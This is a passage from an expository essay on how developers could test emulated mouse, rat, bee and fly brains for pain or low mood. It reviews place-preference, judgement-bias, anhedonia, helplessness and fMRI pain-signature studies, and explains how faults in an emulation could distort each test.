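Software now does much of the scoring. *Faces of time*, a history of coding animal faces, describes a 2018 neural network, trained on more than 5,700 images, that detected pain with 94 per cent accuracy. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.75. In 2026, *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis* used the cloud service PainFace alongside manual scoring, and *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* tracked 13 points on the faces of freely moving mice.

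These programs were trained on real mice, so nobody knows their error rates on animated mice. Most virtual mice also lack a face that can move. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of simulated bodies, describes a recent whole-body mouse skeleton with muscles in its upper limbs. Instead of a face, a developer could read the firing of the brainstem neurons that would close the eyes and pull back the ears. To interpret it, the developer would need recordings of the same neurons in live, grimacing mice.

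### Licking wounds and giving up rewards

After surgery, a trained observer checks a mouse's posture, coat and movement, and whether it is licking its wound. *GrimACE* (2026), which presents an automated cage-side system, calls this kind of check the gold standard. Licking or guarding one spot is better evidence of pain than a flinch because the mouse has to locate the injury and keep attending to it. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* reports that silencing a group of amygdala neurons reduced such behaviour in nerve-injured mice without changing their reflexes. But normal grooming can look like wound licking, and headless flies groom an irritated abdomen, so grooming directed at one spot does not always require a brain.

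Mice in pain also burrow less and build poorer nests, and painkillers can restore some of these activities. An emulated mouse that builds no nest might be in pain, but it might equally have faulty motor circuits or no sense of cold.

Other tests offer the animal a choice. In *The Use of an FR1 Schedule Operant Approach-Avoidance Paradigm*, Salcido, Argenbright and colleagues (2022) let animals with inflamed paws or injured nerves give up a reward to avoid a painful stimulus. In *The Operant Plantar Thermal Assay*, mice could reach a reward only by standing in a painfully hot chamber. Clonidine made them stay longer without changing how far they walked, so general sluggishness probably doesn't explain the longer stays.

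A mouse deciding whether to stay on a hot floor for food has to weigh the pain against the reward, which a reflex circuit alone cannot do. An emulated mouse would therefore need appetite as well as pain. If its hunger circuits were too weak, it would abandon the food when the floor was only slightly warm and appear to be in severe pain. It might also stay on a hot floor and appear comfortable because its hunger circuits were too strong.

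Many of these tests require training. *Probing pain aversion in rats with the "Heat Escape Threshold" paradigm* (Hogri, Baltov and colleagues, 2023) introduces one that measures an unlearned attempt to escape from heat. The test detected inflammation in a rat's paw. A developer could use it on an emulation that cannot yet learn, although it would reveal little about pain that continues without heat.

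### Relief as a reward

Ongoing pain is hard to detect because there is no stimulus for the animal to react to. In *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain*, King, Vera-Portocarrero and colleagues (2009) got around this by reasoning that relief from pain is rewarding. A painkiller that healthy animals do not enjoy should therefore become rewarding to an animal in pain, and the animal should then prefer a place where it has felt that relief. This method is called conditioned place preference, and drug researchers had long used it to find out whether animals like a drug.

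In *Contribution of afferent pathways to nerve injury-induced spontaneous pain and evoked hypersensitivity*, King and Porreca describe the procedure in a follow-up experiment. Some rats had surgery to tie off a spinal nerve, and others had sham surgery that left the nerve intact. The test box had three chambers, two of which had different floors (rough or smooth) and walls (striped or plain grey). Before training, the rats showed no preference between these two.

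Fourteen days after surgery, each rat received saline and spent 30 minutes shut in one of the two chambers. Four hours later it received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent 30 minutes in the other. Both injections went into the rostral ventromedial medulla, a part of the brainstem that can amplify pain signals in the spinal cord. When the rats could later move freely, the injured ones spent more time in the lidocaine chamber than they had before training, but the uninjured ones did not.

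King and colleagues had already found the same pattern with two kinds of nerve injury and several treatments, including spinal clonidine and ω-conotoxin, which relieve ongoing nerve pain in patients. In the follow-up, King and Porreca destroyed spinal neurons that have the NK-1 receptor, many of which send pain signals to the brain, four weeks before injuring the nerve. After the injury, the rats developed neither the usual sensitivity to touch and heat nor a preference for the lidocaine chamber. Each group had only six to eight rats, but the result suggests that the preference depends on pain signals reaching the brain.

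This is much better evidence of felt pain than a reflex. No one is touching the rat when it chooses a chamber, so the choice cannot be a reaction to a pinch. The rat has to connect a place with a change in its condition, remember the connection and act on it later. The results from uninjured rats rule out the simplest alternative, that lidocaine in this part of the brainstem is pleasant for any rat. The test also depends on whether the animal's state was bad enough for relief to matter, which is close to what people mean by unpleasantness.

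The preference does not prove that the rat feels anything, because a few lines of code could produce it, just as they could produce lasting avoidance in a simulated fly. The case that rats feel pain is stronger because their brains resemble ours and because drugs that relieve pain in patients produce the preference. The case for an emulation would have the same support only if the emulation faithfully reproduced the relevant circuits.

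Another approach lets the animal dose itself. In *Clonidine maintains intrathecal self-administration in rats following spinal nerve ligation* (2006), rats with injured nerves kept giving themselves the painkiller clonidine, delivered into the fluid around the spinal cord. Working for a painkiller is good evidence of pain if the drug has no other appeal.

Morphine can also be rewarding without relieving pain. *A medial prefrontal cortex-nucleus acumens corticotropin-releasing factor circuitry for neuropathic pain-increased susceptibility* compared nerve-injured mice with mice that had sham surgery. After three sessions with a low dose of morphine, the injured mice preferred the place where they received it, while the uninjured mice needed five sessions or a larger dose. The paper attributes this to the injured mice being more susceptible to reward, partly because the low dose did not change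 their pain thresholds. But relief may still have contributed to their preference, since ketamine can reduce the unpleasantness of pain long after thresholds have returned to their previous level. For an emulation, a painkiller that healthy animals do not find rewarding would be a better choice.

### Giving an emulation a painkiller

To repeat King's test, developers would have to decide what the painkiller does inside the model. Opioids reduce the amount of transmitter that some neurons release and make others harder to excite. In a simple model, the fraction of receptors that the drug occupies is

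f = C / (C + K)

C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. If rⱼ is the relative number of receptors on neuron j, from 0 to 1, a developer could weaken its outgoing connections and add a term that lowers the voltage of each receiving neuron i with receptors of its own:

wⱼᵢ → wⱼᵢ (1 − a f rⱼ)

extra term in dvᵢ/dt = −b f rᵢ

The constants a and b set the strength of the two effects. If a is 0.8 and neuron j has the maximum number of receptors, a dose that occupies half of them weakens its connections by 40 per cent. The values of r, a, b and K would have to come from experiments on tissue, because an ordinary connectome doesn't include them.

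Lidocaine is much easier to model because it stops neurons from firing. The developer could prevent all neurons in the emulated rostral ventromedial medulla from firing for 30 simulated minutes, without knowing where any drug receptors are. Real lidocaine also blocks nerve fibres that pass through the injected area, so the model should block those too.

Sandberg described a more complete painkiller to Ars Technica: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends virtual painkillers, or leaving out pain systems, as a precaution. For the place-preference test, a developer could remove the signals during one training session and restore them afterwards. But removing signals that come from the body would not relieve pain that began in the brain, for example in a faulty loop of neurons exciting one another. The emulated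 mouse would then learn no preference and appear free of pain. Repeating the test with several painkillers that act at different points would reduce this risk.

As with the fly, a developer should first check that the emulated mouse can learn something harmless, such as which chamber contains sugar. It would also have to keep the memory until the test, through the gap of several simulated hours between sessions.

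Some of the controls are easier to run in software. A developer can start an injured copy and an uninjured copy from the same saved state, then repeat the test with the chambers swapped. But testing a hundred copies would not be equivalent to testing a hundred mice, because every copy would have the same wiring errors.

If the uninjured copy prefers the lidocaine chamber, a fault in the emulation might be causing pain without any injury. The same preference in healthy rats would have suggested that lidocaine is rewarding, but King and colleagues' healthy rats showed no such preference. Developers should therefore treat the copy's preference as a warning and pause to look for the cause.

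### How faults could mislead each test

The table sets out what each test requires of an emulated mouse and how errors in the model could distort the result.

| Test | What the emulation must include | Possible false alarm | What could hide pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal reflex | Sensory nerves, spinal cord, muscles of the tail or paw | A cord that reacts without a brain; connections that are too strong | No spinal cord; weak output to the muscles |
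| Grimace scale | Brainstem neurons that control the face, and either facial muscles or a way to read those neurons | Sleep, stress or grooming; a poor conversion of firing into expression | Very brief or long-lasting pain; a fault in the insula; a rigid face |
| Guarding and wound licking | Spinal cord, a map of the body in the brain, coordinated limbs | Ordinary grooming; a movement circuit stuck in a loop | Clumsy limbs; pain with no clear location |
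| Trade-off between pain and reward | Appetite, taste or smell, circuits that compare options | Weak appetite, so that mild heat outweighs food | Excessive appetite; inability to leave |
| Self-administered painkiller | Synaptic plasticity, reward circuits, drug receptors, control of a lever | A drug that is rewarding without pain; repetitive pressing | Failure to learn; a drug that does not reach the source of the pain |
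| Conditioned place preference | Synaptic plasticity, memory for places, reward circuits, and either drug receptors or neurons that the developer can silence | A drug that is rewarding without pain; an existing bias towards one chamber | Failure to learn or remember; a drug that does not reach the source of the pain |

Some of these errors affect several tests at once. An emulation that can't learn will test negative on both of the last two, so two negative results would be no more reassuring than one. A grimace and a place preference depend on mechanisms that overlap less, so finding both would be stronger evidence of pain than finding either alone.

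### Eight criteria for sentience

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) faced a similar problem with octopuses and crabs, whose brains are very unlike ours. Their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, written for the British government, uses eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
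3. Neural pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own signalling chemicals change its responses to harm in the way one would expect if they affected pain or distress.
5. It weighs harm against reward in a flexible way.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding a wound.
7. It learns by association, beyond simply becoming more or less responsive to a repeated stimulus.
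8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller, for instance by learning to take it or to prefer a place where it is available.

Birch and colleagues call the evidence strong if they are highly confident that an animal meets at least five criteria, and very strong if it meets seven or more. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five.

An emulated mouse could meet the first four criteria and the sixth before its learning circuits worked, provided it had a spinal cord, a body and a model of the drugs. It might also meet the fifth if the choice involved heat and a food that the original mouse already knew. It could not meet the seventh. In practice it could not meet the eighth either, because a mouse has to learn what a painkiller does before it can seek one out. A mouse that could not learn anything might therefore meet six criteria, which is enough for "strong" evidence.

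That grade would be misleading. As with the fly, copying the anatomy is enough to meet the first three criteria. The fourth is almost as easy to meet if the developer has programmed the simulated painkiller to weaken the pain pathway. Before the emulation can learn, the fifth and sixth are the most informative, and an observer would have to check that nobody had programmed the behaviour directly.

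Testers could also mistake the original mouse's memories for new learning. If the mouse had learned to avoid a striped chamber, its connections might preserve that lesson, and an emulation unable to form new memories might avoid the chamber too. To meet the seventh criterion, an emulation should have to learn something the original never knew.

### A virtual rat that learned to move like a real one

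A simulated rat already walks, rears, grooms and scratches convincingly. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues built it by training an artificial neural network to imitate real rats, rather than by copying the network from a brain (*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, 2024).

The team filmed freely moving rats with six cameras, tracked 23 points on each rat and fitted a virtual skeleton to them. At each moment, the network receives the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second and the current state of the virtual body. It then sets the turning forces at 38 points along the body, which has no muscles. Training used 847 five-second clips and rewarded the network for matching the real rat. The network also imitated movements outside the training clips, and the team ran it on 607 hours of recordings.

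None of the virtual rat's inputs represents tissue damage, and it has no skin that could itch. It scratches because its network was trained to copy the recorded movements of real rats. Given a recording of a rat limping on an injured paw, it might well limp too, and an observer who saw only the animation could easily think it was in pain.

Looking inside the network might add to the confusion. Aldarondo and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex and a movement-related part of the striatum in the real rats. The network's activity predicted the activity of these neurons better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This shows that a system can resemble a brain's movement areas without including any of its pain circuits.

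*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose authors include members of the same team, has the phrase "neuromechanical emulation of animal behavior" in its subtitle. "Emulation" here means reproducing behaviour and does not imply a copied brain.

A virtual rat could pass even King's test through this kind of imitation. If it followed a recording of an injured rat returning to the chamber where that rat had received lidocaine, it would go to the same chamber without having been injured or given any relief. Before treating a place preference as evidence of pain, an observer would need to know that the emulation chose the chamber itself, using circuits copied from the animal and a memory formed during the test.

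## Tests of low mood in rats, bees and flies

King's place-preference test works because a drug can relieve pain for half an hour. Low mood involves no injury that a drug could numb, and it may not show in any single movement, since an animal that has felt bad for weeks can still walk, eat and groom. Researchers look for it in three other ways. Judgement bias tests check whether an animal expects the worst from an ambiguous signal. Tests of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, check whether the animal still seeks out things it normally likes. Tests of learned helplessness check whether the animal still tries to escape harm.

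### An ambiguous tone

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively. In 2004, researchers published the first judgement bias test in animals, which they designed to find out whether rats do something similar. The rats learned to press a lever after one tone to get a food pellet, and to leave it alone after another tone to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. The researchers then moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where a rat might find its cage tilted, its bedding damp or an unfamiliar rat in its cage. The others kept their usual routine.

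Nine days later, the rats began to hear tones between the two they knew, and these new tones brought neither food nor noise. Rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones close to it, as if they expected food less. They also tended to press less often, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two groups ate equally fast and were equally active, so the delay probably did not come from poor appetite or tiredness. However, the experiment's statistics imply that it used only nine rats.

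### Shaken bees and shaken flies

*Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) adapted the test for honeybees, which extend their mouthparts when they expect sugar. Each bee learned that one mixture of two odours came with sugar and another with bitter quinine or, for some bees, a weaker sugar solution. After 12 training trials, the team shook half of the bees for a minute on a laboratory mixer to imitate a honey badger breaking into the nest. All the bees then smelled both mixtures and three in between.

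The 78 shaken bees extended their mouthparts less often than the 69 others to the quinine (or weak-sugar) mixture and the one most like it. They responded normally to the sugar mixture, so they had not lost interest in food. However, the difference was largest for the quinine (or weak-sugar) mixture, which should not have been ambiguous because the bees had already met it in training. Bateson and colleagues think the bees had not fully learned it in 12 trials. Shaking may instead have made the bees better at telling the odours apart.

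Shaking might leave an insect too exhausted to respond, which would look like low mood in a test where doing nothing counts as pessimism. Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, avoided this problem by making fruit flies choose between two tubes. The flies first learned that one odour came with an electric shock and another with sugar. After a minute of shaking or rest, they chose between a tube of plain air and a tube that contained one of the odours or an equal blend of both. The share of flies that approached the blend was about 19 percentage points lower in the shaken group.

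Deakin and colleagues tested only five vials of flies per group for each choice. The blend may also not have been very ambiguous, because flies across both groups approached it about as often as they approached the sugar odour. Shaken flies also approached the sugar odour 16 points less often, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have expected sugar less or valued it less.

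The best insect experiment so far used bumblebees. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement*, trained 48 of them with a screen that turned blue or green. One colour meant strong sugar solution in a chamber on one side, and the other meant weaker solution on the opposite side. Before each test, the team shook some bees for a minute and trapped others under a soft sponge for three seconds. When the screen showed an in-between colour, both stressed groups chose the strong-sugar chamber less often than the unstressed bees did. Every bee made a choice and chose correctly for the two trained colours, so stress had not damaged their memory or colour vision. The experimenters knew which bees they had stressed, which could have influenced their scoring.

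According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies are still the only invertebrates that researchers have tested in this way. Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts pessimism as a sign of anxiety in dogs or rats cannot consistently reject it in bees. Their argument is fair, but it could also lower our confidence about dogs and rats. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* raises the possibility that in some species a bad state changes decisions without any conscious experience.

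### A small and variable effect

Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. On average, animals in worse conditions were 0.20 standard deviations more pessimistic (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37), though results differed a lot between studies. The average difference was 0.43 in tests where the animal chose between two actions and 0.15 in tests where it either acted or did nothing. It was about 0.6 when the analysis kept only the cue with the largest effect in the expected direction, but selecting results this way is bound to raise the average.

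An effect of 0.20 does little to help diagnose one animal. If scores follow a bell curve and distress shifts it by 0.20 standard deviations, a cut-off halfway between the two averages gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 54 per cent each. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.17, so a pessimistic score would raise a 10 per cent probability of distress to 11.5 per cent. Even an effect of 0.6 would raise it only to about 15 per cent.

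Drugs provide a stricter check, because doctors know what many of them do to people's moods. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined 20 drug studies and found an average effect of 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Drugs that act on the adrenaline system, including clonidine, shifted judgement in the opposite direction from expected. Without them the average rose to 0.40 and became significant, but Neville and colleagues left them out only after seeing the results. Drugs expected to worsen mood had larger effects than drugs expected to improve it.

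The effect is also small in people, who can describe how they feel. In *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 516 people whether striped patterns tilted left or right. A correct answer earned a notional £4 for one direction and £1 for the other, and some patterns were so close to vertical that people could only guess. Those who reported more anxiety or depression guessed the £4 direction less often. The team based its sample size on an earlier study in which the correlation with depression scores was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between people.

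### Three causes of the same curve

Procenko and colleagues described their bees' choices with a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B − C) / σ))

P is the probability of choosing the strong-sugar chamber. C is the colour on the screen, from 1 for the strong-sugar colour to 5 for the weak-sugar colour. B is the boundary, the colour at which a bee is equally likely to choose either chamber, and σ is the noise in its judgement. The noise was 0.56 in every group, but the boundary was 3.38 in unstressed bees and 2.55 in shaken ones. For the middle colour (C = 3), the formula gives a 66 per cent chance that an unstressed bee chooses strong sugar and a 31 per cent chance that a shaken bee does.

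The best boundary depends on what the bee expects and what it wants. If the noise is small, it is roughly

B ≈ 3 + (σ / 2) ln[(pₛ vₛ) / (p_w v_w)]

Here pₛ and p_w are the probabilities the bee assigns to strong-sugar and weak-sugar trials, and vₛ and v_w are how much more it values each solution than plain water. If an unstressed bee considers both kinds of trial equally likely, its boundary implies it values strong sugar 3.6 times as much as weak sugar. For a shaken bee, the fraction in brackets has to fall from 3.6 to about 1/4.6.

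Several different changes could have that result in an emulated bee:

| Cause | What changes | Chance of choosing strong sugar at the middle colour |
|---|---|---|
| No stress and no fault | Nothing | 66% |
| Low mood | The bee's estimate of how often strong sugar is on offer falls from 50% to 6% | 31% |
| Wrongly set reward signal | The value of strong sugar falls to 6% of normal | 31% |
| Faulty sense | Every colour registers 0.83 units closer to the weak-sugar colour | 31% |

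Procenko and colleagues favour lower expectations as the explanation, though they find the size of the drop surprising. They set aside a change in reward value because it would require a living bee to start preferring weak sugar solution to strong. In an emulation, one wrongly predicted transmitter could cause this preference. A developer could check by offering both solutions with no colours to interpret. If the emulation prefers the weak one, its reward signal is probably wrong.

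The sensory fault would have to appear between training and testing, for instance because activity left over from one colour distorts the next. If it had been present during training, the emulation would have learned the task with distorted colours and set its boundary between them to match. To check for the fault, the developer could train a second copy with the colours swapped. Low mood would make both copies avoid the strong-sugar chamber. The sensory fault would make the second copy look unusually optimistic, with a 90 per cent chance of choosing strong sugar at the middle colour.

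Bumblebees can seem optimistic because of how they generalise from one colour to another. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, gave some bees an unexpected drop of sugar after training. As in earlier work, these bees visited an ambiguous colour more often than the others. But they tended to visit a colour beyond the rewarded one less often, so they were not simply more optimistic about every colour. Animals trained to tell a good colour from a bad one often prefer colours even further from the bad one, and the extra sugar seemed to weaken this preference. In a follow-up experiment designed to remove the preference, the difference between the groups also disappeared. Developers should therefore test colours outside the trained range as well as those in the middle.

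Finding a fault would not prove that the emulation is content. An emulation that gets almost no reward from strong sugar might get little from anything else, and a life without pleasure could be bad in itself.

### Sugar water and lost pleasure

Researchers usually test rodents for loss of pleasure (anhedonia) by offering the animal two bottles, one of plain water and one of sugar water. The animal's preference is the amount of sugar water it drinks divided by the total amount it drinks. Healthy rats and mice strongly prefer the sugar water, and researchers interpret a weaker preference as anhedonia. Neville and colleagues report that antidepressants generally strengthen the preference, as expected. The test requires little training, so a developer could use it on an emulation that has not yet learned anything.

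Thirst and body size can both distort the result. A rat that drinks 8 millilitres of sugar water and 2 of plain water has a preference of 80 per cent. If thirst makes it drink 4 more millilitres of plain water, its preference falls to 57 per cent, even though it drinks the same amount of sugar water. Some laboratories measure only how much sugar water a rat drinks, which makes small rats seem to enjoy it less than large ones.

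The more serious doubt is whether the sugar test measures anhedonia. Neville and colleagues cite research in which depressed people preferred sugar water to plain water as much as other people did. In the 2004 rat experiment, the rats from unpredictable housing drank as much sugar solution as the others, though they were slower to press for food. Either they were not anhedonic, or one of the tests gave a misleading result.

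Flies have a version of the test. *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response* describes male flies that were deprived of food and water and exposed to repeated vibration they could not stop. Afterwards, the flies often did not eat sweet glycerol, even when hungry. Lithium, a drug for mood disorders, reduced the effect, which makes exhaustion a less likely explanation, but it also made unstressed flies climb excessively, so it may have increased activity in general.

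Current fly models would give meaningless results on a test like this. In the model that Shiu and colleagues built, lowering the single number that scales every synapse would make the simulated fly seem to have lost interest in sugar. At the value they chose, the fly responds to sugar regardless of what has happened to it before. Before using such a test, a developer would need to show that the emulation eats more when hungry and less when full, as a live fly does.

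### Helplessness and the emulation that does nothing

In the 1960s, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, put dogs through 64 pairings of a tone with a shock. *From helplessness to controllability* recounts that these dogs later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump a low hurdle, which other dogs learned to do easily. Two younger students in the same laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, set out to explain this accidental discovery.

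Researchers use a standard design with three groups to separate the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. Animals in the first group receive shocks that they can stop, for instance by pressing a panel. Each animal in the second group is "yoked" to one in the first, so it gets the same shocks at the same times but cannot affect them. The third group gets no shocks. When all the animals later have a chance to escape, the yoked ones often fail to try. As *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* explains, shocks that an animal can stop do not have this effect, so the lack of control must be responsible.

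In *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested flies in a small chamber that delivers pulses of heat. Flies with no control over the pulses took longer to escape, walked less and temporarily learned less well. In *Discrete Serotonin Systems Mediate Memory Enhancement and Escape Latencies*, Sitaraman, Kramer and colleagues (2017) also found that flies escaped more slowly after unpredictable heat. But the same flies remembered better which place was hot once they could control the heat, so slow escape does not always mean that a fly has given up.

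Yoking can also fail by chance. In *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila*, one group of flies got warmer whenever they walked, and yoked flies received the same heat regardless of what they did. Some yoked flies happened to be walking when much of their heat arrived. Such a fly could learn that walking is dangerous and stand still to avoid the heat rather than because of low mood.

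In 2016 Maier and Seligman proposed that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and that animals learn when they have control. This reversed their earlier theory, in which animals learn that nothing they do will help. The earlier theory was the usual explanation for decades, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a recent review, still gives it. In rats, prolonged shocks activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, and these neurons suppress escape. If the rat can stop the shocks, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those neurons. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, which applies the theory to buildings, calls the evidence for the new view strong.

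Under the old theory, an emulation with fixed connections could not become helpless, because it could not learn that its actions were useless. Such an emulation could become passive without learning anything under the new theory, and stay passive even when it was able to escape, if it had the circuits that respond to prolonged harm but a faulty circuit for detecting control.

An emulation in development might often lack control. Its builders might run the brain before connecting it to a body, or with a body that ignores most of its commands. If a faulty pain pathway were active during such a run, the emulation, like a yoked animal, could do nothing to stop the harmful signal, so its stillness would not show that it was free of distress.

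An emulation may also stay still for harmless reasons. The fly brain built by Shiu and colleagues is silent without a stimulus, and a disconnected motor neuron would keep a contented emulation still. Recordings from inside the model could help distinguish these cases. Silence throughout the brain would suggest that very little is happening. In an emulated rat, strong activity in the dorsal raphe along with suppressed escape commands would be more worrying, although the serotonin neurons there could be active for other reasons. The developer should then pause the run and look for the source of the activity. After fixing it, they could give the rat control over something harmless, such as a light, to check that its actions can affect what it senses and that it can learn this.

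### Two copies of one saved state

Animal experiments need large groups partly because individuals differ. A laboratory would need nearly 400 animals in each of two separate groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A developer can instead train one emulation, save its state and load that state into both arms of the test, so that both copies start with the same genes, memories and habits, such as a preference for turning left.

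If differences between individuals caused 90 per cent of the variation in scores, removing them would reduce the requirement to about 40 runs per arm. The remaining variation would come from random noise in the simulation. But the result would apply to one emulated animal, and another of the same species might react differently.

Reloading the saved state also solves a problem with ambiguous cues. Researchers usually give no reward after them, so an animal tested repeatedly may learn to expect nothing from them and begin to look pessimistic. Procenko and colleagues retrained their bees between tests to limit this. A developer could reload the emulation before every test, so that it would see an ambiguous colour for the first time in each one.

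Copying can ruin a yoked experiment, however. Suppose one copy can stop the heat by moving, and a second copy receives a recording of the same heat. If both start from the same state with the same random noise, they will move at the same moments. The heat will then stop whenever the second copy moves, so that copy cannot discover that it lacks control. The developer would have to give the copies different noise, then check that relief no longer coincides with the second copy's movements.

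A judgement bias test requires the emulation to know what the two cues mean, and current fly models with fixed connections cannot learn this. *Effect of pre-session discrimination training on performance in a judgement bias test* reports that a considerable share of live dogs also never learned the task well enough for the test. The developer could instead train the original animal before scanning its brain. If the scan captured synapse strengths accurately enough, the emulation might already know the task, and the developer could confirm this with the two trained cues before trying an ambiguous one.

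Another approach is to use behaviour that needs no training. Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, measured how closely flies keep to the walls of an open space. The flies generally kept closer to the walls after unpleasant experiences and strayed further from them after pleasant ones. A simulated fly might stay near the walls because it steers poorly, so its builder would have to check that it can walk across the middle.

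These tests also take time. The flies' whole procedure lasts about ten minutes and the honeybees' training about an hour, but the rats spent nine days in their new housing before the first ambiguous tone. If an emulation ran at a tenth of natural speed, those nine days would take three months. *Assessing animal affect* (Jones, Neville and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated version for rats, in which the animal starts each trial by putting its nose into a food trough. Automation saves the experimenter's time, but an emulation would still have to go through every trial.

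The test may also cause the distress it is meant to detect. Forty runs in the stressed arm would mean forty episodes of shaking or damp bedding, and if Bostrom and Shulman are right about copies, each one matters morally. Reloading the saved state erases the emulation's memory of the episode, but the episode still happened. A yoked experiment is worse because it inflicts harm that the subject cannot escape. Any limit on repeated runs should apply to these tests.

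Developers could avoid much of this by using only rewards. Procenko and colleagues trained their bees with strong and weak sugar solutions and no punishment, and Lagisz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 in studies that used two rewards. Instead of stressing one copy of the emulation, developers could give it an unexpected treat, as in Strang and Muth's experiment. If that made it more optimistic than the untreated copy, developers would know that the test could detect at least some changes in the emulation.

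Comparing the treated and untreated copies would still reveal only the effect of the treatment. If a fault had already made the emulation miserable when the developer saved its state, both copies would start out equally miserable, and the difference between them might look normal. To detect this earlier misery, the developer would have to check the untreated copy's senses and reward signals for faults that can produce the same curve as misery, then compare its curve with those of live animals trained on the same task.

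## The brain-scan signature of human pain

Almost none of the tests so far would work on an emulation that could not move, choose or answer questions. Its developers could still read the activity of its neurons, and researchers can estimate a healthy person's pain from brain activity alone. The best-known method is the Neurologic Pain Signature, a map that gives each small part of the brain a weight. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, derived it from brain scans of volunteers.

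A high score on this signature could support three claims. The weakest is that a healthy person with this score would probably report pain. A stronger one is that the score indicates pain rather than another intense sensation. The strongest is that whoever has the score is suffering. A developer worried about distress needs the strongest claim, which has the least evidence.

### A weighted map of the brain

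Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, fresh blood flows to them within a few seconds and the scanner detects the change. The scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Wager and colleagues first scanned 20 people while heating their left forearms for 10 seconds at a time. They chose four temperatures for each person, one warm and three increasingly painful, with averages from 41 to 47°C. Each person had 12 trials at each temperature and rated the heat on a nine-point scale.

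Averaging each person's scans at each temperature produced 80 maps with known ratings. The maps had far more voxels than there were ratings to predict, so many different sets of weights would have fitted the data. To narrow them down, the team kept only brain areas that earlier research had linked to pain and looked for patterns of voxels that rose and fell together. A regression selected the patterns that helped to predict the ratings, and the team converted the result into one weight per voxel. The score for a new scan is a weighted sum:

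S = Σᵥ kᵥ bᵥ

Here bᵥ is how much the signal in voxel v changes during the stimulus, and kᵥ is that voxel's weight. Activity in parts of the insula, thalamus and anterior cingulate cortex raises the score, while activity in voxels with negative weights lowers it.

To check the method, the team trained it on 19 people, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for each of the 20 people. The predictions differed from the real ratings by about one point on average.

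### How well the score predicts reported pain

The team then applied the same weights to three new groups. The table's sensitivity and specificity are for a test that counts any score above a threshold as pain. The last column shows how often the higher-scoring of two scans from the same person came from the more painful condition.

| Painful heat compared with | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct when comparing two scans |
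|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 20 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Waiting for the heat | 20 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Recalling the heat | 20 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Warmth, second group | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Warmth, third group | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| A photograph of an ex-partner, third group | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Warmth, fourth group before a painkiller | 21 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The first three rows overstate the signature's accuracy because the team picked the best threshold for each comparison after seeing the scores. The threshold was 1.40 for the comparison with warmth but only 0.36 for the comparison with waiting. The team scanned the second group with a stronger magnet, so it estimated a new threshold for that group as well. Only the results for the last two groups show how well the signature works with the threshold fixed at 1.40. If the probability of pain was 10 per cent before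 the scan, a positive result would raise it to 68 per cent using the figures in the first row, and to 30 per cent using the third group's figures for warmth.

Comparing two scans of the same person avoids the need for a threshold. But this method also identified the more intense of two painless levels of warmth every time, so the person may not be in pain even during the scan with the higher score.

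Brain scans may also fail to explain why some people report more pain than others. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* (2022) found that brain activation followed changes in the stimulus within each person, but not differences between people in how much pain they reported. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging-Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) did find a link between activation and a person's sensitivity to pain. It also found weaker links for touch, sound and sight, so the relationship was not unique to pain.

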